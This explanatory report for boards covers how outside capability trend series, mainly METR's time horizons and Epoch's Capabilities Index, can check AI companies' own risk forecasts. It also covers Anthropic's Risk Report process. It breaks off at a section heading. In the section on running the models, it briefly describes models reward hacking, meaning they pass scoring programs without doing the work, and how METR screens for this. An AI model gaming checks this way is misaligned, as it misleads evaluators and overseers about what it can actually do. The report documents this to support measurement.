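# Outside data on AI capability trends as a check on AI companies' own risk reporting

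## What a capability trend series is, and what a board compares it with

A capability trend series measures how quickly AI models are improving at something by applying one method to many models released at different times. Research groups and government institutes outside the AI companies publish several such series. These are particularly relevant to company directors because the people who build a company's models also forecast what the next ones will be able to do, and the board relies mostly on those forecasts to judge risk. If a forecast is too low, the safeguards that depend on it come too late, and directors have few ways to notice beforehand.

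Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been fairly open about how hard the forecasting is. Its first safety policy called for a margin between the models it tested and dangerous ones, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Its log of changes to that policy still includes a 2024 admission that its techniques could not give confident predictions of such a margin, and that it had used "rough predictions" instead (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

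Incentives make the problem worse, because a forecast of modest progress makes the next model easier to approve, and the people who write the forecast usually want to build that model. Even without that motive, they can go wrong by assuming that last year's pace will continue. Outside data gives directors an independent check on the company's forecast. It is a poor substitute for that forecast, though, because the forecasters know things that no outsider does, such as how much computing power the company has set aside and how its unfinished models are scoring.

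### Tests and what distorts them

Most of the evidence starts with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. SWE-bench, for example, consists of about 2,300 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and a model gets credit when its fix passes the project's own tests. A capability evaluation is a broader test of whether a model can do something that matters for a decision, and it may draw on benchmarks, expert judgement or trials with people. For example, Anthropic checked early on whether its models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, to judge how far the models could act on their own.

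The score depends on the scaffold and on elicitation as well as on the model. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. A simple one for programming lets the model open files, run commands, read error messages and try again. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the resulting error was probably small. But a weak scaffold and weak elicitation both make a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous because it can falsely reassure a board.

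A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A staff survey is still evidence, but it comes from the same people whose expectations the board is trying to check.

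New tests had not solved this by August, when Anthropic's next report again described its best task-based evaluations as saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report on a personal blog. Outside testers have the same trouble. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Saturation also makes progress appear to slow on a chart of scores. A model that goes from 90% to 95% on a test has halved its failures but gains only five points, where an earlier model may have gained thirty.

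Three further terms describe what a board does with measurements:

- A key risk indicator is a measured quantity that an organisation watches because a change in it signals a change in risk. A bank watches the share of borrowers who have missed a payment, since that share tends to rise before the losses do.
- An internal projection is a company's own forecast of what its future models will be able to do, and when. Anthropic has such projections: as Zinner notes, METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that the company's redactions kept it from discussing in public.
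- A reference series is a set of measurements over time, made outside the company, against which a board can compare the company's own figures. METR's record of 50% time horizons is one. For each model, METR estimates the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the model would succeed half the time.

### How a series differs from a score, a ranking and a forecast

Suppose a tester runs the same tasks on three models, from January 2025, July 2025 and January 2026, and finds time horizons of one, two and four hours. Each result is a single evaluation, which can establish whether a model has passed a given threshold, and release decisions often depend on this. Calculating a growth rate requires comparing results over time. For a quantity that grows from v₁ to v₂ over a period T, the doubling time is T × ln 2 ÷ ln(v₂/v₁). Here, T is 12 months, so the doubling time is 12 × ln 2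 ÷ ln 4, or six months.

A leaderboard also covers many models, but it ranks them, and the ranking could stay the same even if every developer doubled its pace. Many leaderboards also accept results from developers who each used their own scaffold, so part of the gap between two entries may come from the software around the models. A trend series needs a constant method. When the tester changes the tasks or the scoring, the series has a version break, and a jump at that date may reflect only the new method. Testers usually fix this by running the old models again under the new method, which costs money and is impossible for models that developers have withdrawn.

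An expert making a forecast can take into account developments that don't yet show up in test results, such as a new training method or a data centre about to open, but nobody can check the forecast until its date arrives. A series records only what has already happened, and turning it into a forecast requires assuming that the pace will hold. So a director who sets an internal projection beside a reference series is comparing the company's forecast with an extrapolation. A gap between them might mean that the projection is wrong, or that the pace is about to change and the company knows why. Either way, the directors can ask management to explain the gap, and management should be able to do so.

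### What Anthropic's directors receive

How useful that question is to a board depends on what the board receives and when. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the fullest public account of such a procedure. It took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report sets out the threats the company considers, the evidence on what its models can do, the safeguards in place and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

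The company's own experts draft the report, collect internal criticism of it, and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They send the report to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it, along with their decision and the internal criticism. The Trust is a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

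Directors therefore usually learn of a judgement after management has made it. They can still object, starting from the internal criticism that comes with the report. But a comparison with outside data at this stage mostly informs the next decision.

Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, approval from two people is enough. One of them is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, which would include what counts as a "major role".

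The policy's list of required contents also doesn't oblige Anthropic to give the board a projection of what its next models will be able to do. The policy deals with the future more narrowly. One of its thresholds covers a doubling in the pace of progress, whether Anthropic has observed it or expects it. Where the company relies on marginal risk, it must also set out what it knows about how its "current and future model capabilities" compare with those of competitors. A director who wants a dated, numerical projection to test against a reference series would probably have to ask for one.

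A Risk Report can also be out of date. It describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, directors near the end of the cycle may be relying on an account that is about seven months old. Anthropic used the full 30 days for the August 2026 edition, which it published on 14 August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models as of 15 July. Anthropic partly covers the interval between reports with a duty to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than those it has already analysed. That protects the board only if Anthropic recognises the jump when it happens, and the company has told investors that it sometimes fails to recognise jumps in time.

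The August report ran to 186 pages. Much of it is a structured argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list among that argument's limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Directors are unlikely to test such a document line by line, so there is reason to want outside reviewers. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should next time. METR reviewed one section anyway, as part of a wider study inside the company, and published its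 view on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report.

Other developers arrange this differently. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can hold back a model's release over safety concerns. Google DeepMind, owned by Alphabet, refers such questions to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg.

### Where outside figures come from, and what to ask of them

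Three kinds of organisation supply reference series. Independent evaluators, such as METR, run their own tests on models and publish the results. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number. Government institutes also test models directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* to show governments, industry and the public where capabilities stand and where they may be heading.

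A board can use such sources to learn how fast the field is moving and where its own company stands in it. These are easy to confuse, but a company's rate of improvement can differ from the field's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of METR's study inside Anthropic, gives figures for both Anthropic and the field. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Both figures could be right if Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals, so an Anthropic director could not conclude from the difference alone that somebody had made a mistake.

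The pace of the field matters mainly for timing. If models across the field are improving faster than the company's internal projection, the company may have scheduled its safeguards, and the testing of them, too late.

The company's position relative to competitors affects other decisions. Under its policy, Anthropic must delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company that overestimated its competitors would fail to recognize when it had to delay, and would also underestimate its marginal risk.

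Public series are weaker evidence about a company's standing among its competitors than about the pace of progress, because they mostly cover models that developers have released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, and said it had no plans to release it. Anthropic's directors could compare that model with the best public models, but not with any that its competitors had not released.

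## METR's time horizons and how they are measured

METR's time horizons are the best-known reference series. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. Unlike a score of 70%, a time horizon has a unit, the working time of a human expert, so a reader can see how far apart a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 are on the same scale.

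To measure time horizons, METR chooses tasks, finds out how long people need for them, and fits a curve to the models' results. Some of these steps mainly affect how long the horizons are, while others affect how fast they seem to grow, which is what a forecast depends on.

### Tasks and human times

From January 2026 until its November update, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. It had 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from machine-learning research, according to METR's research note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Each comes with full instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but it rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

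METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the series, explains how it times people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half.

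*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that about four people usually try each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

These times are approximate. METR believes that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but the people METR hires have never seen the project before, so they probably take longer than an expert doing the same task in their own job. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

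### Running the models

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks, which it uses for elicitation, meaning that it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times independently on each task in the main suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. (The research note on modelling gives eight as the typical number of runs.) The runs in theory take about a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task needs repair.

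Models sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this by hand and with language models and keyword searches. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. They also check whether the model ran out of its text allowance. The final scores therefore depend partly on human judgement, and any cheating the reviewers miss makes a model look more capable than it is.

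### The curve and its two readings

METR now has a pass or a fail for every run. For each model separately, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks often come in families of similar problems, so METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

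METR estimated in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. If β is 0.6 (an illustrative value), the model's chance of success is 50% on a 320-minute task, where the two logarithms cancel. It is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%, on a task half as long, and about 35% on one twice as long. For an 80% chance, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be shorter than the horizon by a factor of 2^2.31, or almost five, which makes the 80% horizon about 65 minutes. With a steeper curve, at β = 1, it would be about two hours.

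The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be wide. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Which figure a board should look at depends on the risk. Even an 80% success rate is too low if a company wants to leave a model in charge of something that must not fail, but a 50% rate is more than enough for an attacker who can try again after each failure.

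The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. METR (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

Easy tasks can distort the 50% figure in a similar way. In its research note on modelling, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened its curve and stretched it to the right.

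METR publishes a confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon varies. For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about three to twelve hours.

### Whose hours they are

A five-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert five hours. The hours measure the task's difficulty, though many people take them to mean how long the model can work alone. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

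A set of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals the next fault and the work is hard to divide.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, many of which the model either always passes or always fails. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset: all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying therefore helps less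 than the 50% rate suggests. Six independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks.

### How the series has changed

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. The best models' 50% time horizon on those tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

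Version 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some because their instructions were confusing or because models could cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR also switched to Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, but the switch made little difference to the results on the new suite.

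METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed a different scaffold. Among the 14, the time horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models rose. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 and Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. The trend line became steeper, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria.

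In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fits its curves. An extra term had made every curve too flat, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. According to METR, the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 and the doubling times METR published in January predate the correction. Because the mistake had widened the gap between weak and strong models' horizons, the corrected growth should be somewhat slower.

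By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated". This made estimates much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The fit needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point, and when a model passes nearly everything, there are too few failures to locate that point precisely. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

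### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published their update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks to the suite that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Alongside the time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues model another measure, the MCI, which has its own appendix.

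Time horizons continued to grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

Results were weaker where success depended on judgement. In one exercise, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if an evaluation can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff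 to use. The grades also suggest progress, but a handful of verbal grades isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

A board should therefore treat the 3.6-month figure as a growth rate only for tasks with checkable answers. A company that internally projects that judgement will remain the bottleneck in automating research could accept METR's figure and still forecast slow progress overall.

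### What a version break does to a forecast

In January 2026, a company could have used METR's data to project the time horizon of the best models one year ahead. A quantity with a doubling time of d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. For models released since 2023, the original suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, and version 1.1 gave 131 days. The shorter doubling time raises the projected growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Starting the fit in 2024 changes the projected growth more. The table applies each of METR's doubling times to the horizon that the same suite gave for Opus 4.5.

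| Suite | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Opus 4.5 horizon | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 289 minutes | 22 hours |
| Version 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 320 minutes | 37 hours |
| Original | 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 289 minutes | 49 hours |
| Version 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 320 minutes | 92 hours |

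All four rows use METR's own published figures, yet the highest projection is about four times the lowest. The choice of starting year affects the projection more than the change of task suite does. A forecaster who wanted a reassuring or alarming number could therefore get one without making an error a reviewer could identify. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day doubling time, which corresponds to anything from 4.8-fold to almost 11-fold growth in a year.

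Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice when she published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and that pace implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She wasn't sure whether growth had recently sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above roughly 40 hours. Five weeks later METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6. With the correction made in March, that estimate is about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

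The work week that The Information reported in November, taken as 40 hours, falls between the second and third rows of the table and at the top end of Cotra's range. This fits the faster trends better than the old seven-month one, but it doesn't show which of the two rows is closer to the truth, because METR measured the newer models on different tasks.

For the same reason, the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update doesn't prove that progress sped up in 2026. It is shorter than the 131 days (4.3 months) that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) it gave for models since 2024. Newsroom America says that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four is close to the later fit on version 1.1. If a director hears that the doubling time has gone "from seven months to under four,"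 the difference reflects changes in the tasks and the period covered, as well as any change in the models.

### How far to trust the level and the slope

A board can use the level of METR's time horizons to judge how capable the best models are now, and the slope to judge how fast they are improving. Errors in the human completion times distort the level much more than the slope.

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an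 error of that size, the horizon for Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours, before counting the sampling error in METR's own interval.

If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, so the slope of the trend on a logarithmic scale doesn't change. The only timing problem that ErnestScribbler could not test is an error that varies with task length. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

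Some known corrections would raise the level of METR's time horizons, and others would lower it. ErnestScribbler estimates that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Most of the alternatives that METR tried in March would lower the figures for recent models. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced 50% horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for noise in the task lengths might reduce them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Noise inflates horizons because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times.

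A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects noise in the measure.

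All this makes the level of the time horizon a poor trigger for decisions. If a safeguard were due when models reached a horizon of 40 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, could make the safeguard four or five months early or late at recent growth rates. The same error would hardly affect a comparison of growth in a company's internal projection with growth in METR's series.

The slope still depends on the choice of tasks and start date. ErnestScribbler's variations kept METR's selection of tasks, and the stability within 10% applies only to errors in measuring how long people take. Replacing part of the suite changed the doubling time by about 20%, and starting the trend a year later changed it even more.

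Nguyen and Fithian also question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate task difficulty and model ability together from the record of which models passed each task. On METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

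Their curve did better than a standard fit on all 12 of their measures of how well it predicted results on held-out task families. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and the two methods gave almost the same results for the strongest models. So the flat stretch has little effect on estimates of the current level. It mainly undermines claims about the past, such as the claim that a 2024 model was "four times as capable" as a 2023 model because its horizon was four times as long.

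Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to show well how models compare with each other, even where the human times attached to them are misleading.

The November update moved to tasks longer than those in version 1.1, and nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily at those lengths. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be more stretches where difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly with task length. Horizons could jump from one week to four with little gain in ability where it rises slowly, or stall while models kept improving where it rises quickly.

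Past data do not settle which curve to extend when forecasting time horizons. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible models to METR's version 1.1 data. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

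## Epoch's Capabilities Index and how it joins benchmarks

METR had to replace its tasks when models became too capable for them, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, saturated faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% as recently as early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports a score of 98%, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement.

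Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed to get around this by putting many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, so that hard benchmarks can measure capability where easy ones stop being informative. Epoch turned the method into a public series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

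### The formula

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score to expect from a model on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

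For instance, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21 and WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points on WeirdML. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so a benchmark like ARC-AGI stays useful for about a year and one like WeirdML for two and a half. Steep benchmarks separate models of similar capability well, but they stop being useful sooner.

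METR's curve has the same shape. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Each definition depends on the other, so Epoch estimates C, D and α together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This is how item response theory normally works. An exam board can use it to compare students who sat different papers, as long as enough students sat more than one.

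Epoch AI points out that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models, which can be very different from how difficult they are for people. The index's scores are not expressed in a human unit. Epoch also mostly uses one overall score per benchmark, which is less detailed than the task-by-task results that Nguyen and Fithian used.

### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, each have a steepness of 0.1. Testers ran an old model only on X, a new model only on Y, and a third model on both.

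| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 120 |
| Linking | 88% | 27% | 140 |
| New | not tested | 50% | 150 |

If the old model's capability is 120, its 50% score on X means that the difficulty of X is also 120. The formula can be rearranged as C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α to find the linking model's capability. Its 88% on X gives ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ÷ 0.1, or about 20, so its capability is 140. Its 27% on Y gives about −10, so the difficulty of Y is 150. The new model scored 50% on Y, so its capability is also 150, which is 30 points above the old model's. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on Y and the new one about 95% on X, the two scores that were missing.

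The comparison depends entirely on the linking model. If that model had scored 94% on X, the gap between the old and new models would be 37 or 38 points. A difference of six percentage points on one test would have added the equivalent of half a year of progress at the recent pace. The example also assumes the steepness is known, but Epoch has to estimate it, and four scores are too few for that. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one odd result has less effect.

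### Anchors, intervals and entry rules

The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If c is a model's capability before this rescaling, then:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

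One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A score of 160 means nothing by itself, and a model at 160 is not 23% more capable than one at 130, but differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that, in theory, going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. A growth rate such as "14 points a year" depends on the choice of anchors, but a comparison of growth rates, such as "twice as fast as before", does not.

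Epoch switched to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computer now draws many complete sets of values, each plausible given the scores, instead of looking for one best set. An AI model's published ECI is its average across the sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and gives the computer no information about release dates, developers or computing power. Any upward trend therefore comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer models are better.

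The new method also makes it easier to compare two models. Their intervals may overlap a lot because both depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties, but Epoch can count how often one model scores higher than the other across the full sets of values. Epoch fixes the values of the two anchor models, so they have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

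Epoch gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, fall between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. Under Epoch's assumptions about noise, the uncertainty in a capability estimate from a single score s is proportional to 1/√(s(1 − s)). The uncertainty is therefore about three and a half times as large for a score of 98% as for a score of 50%.

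This qualifies Epoch's claim at launch that the index was "saturation-proof". OpenAI lists 98%, 99.9% and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on three hard benchmarks, and none of those scores could count towards the four. The index can keep measuring the best models only while people keep writing harder tests, which they have done so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had begun tracking 22 more benchmarks within about a month, and that seven of the latest ones fed into the index.

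Many models can spend more or less effort on a problem before answering. Epoch publishes one value per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark at any setting. This suits a risk assessment, which is about the most a model can do, but it may overstate what people get from the same model at lower-effort settings.

### Current values and pace

These values come from the data that Epoch AI used for its trend analysis on 1 September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian model.

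| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Later that month GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By mid-November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them on Epoch's own work and found that neither met the standard for an employee.

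The record score has risen almost linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year. Extending the newer trend line to September 2026 gives a score of 165 to 166, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra scored. The line reaches 168.8 on 3 December, and Epoch's 90% interval for a new record model on that date is 165.2 to 175.0.

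The record score rises in steps, though. In Epoch's data, no model beat Claude Fable 5 between early June and mid-August, by which time the trend line had risen two points above that model's score. A board that looked at the index in August might have concluded that progress was slowing, and would have had to revise that conclusion a few weeks later.

### Why past values change

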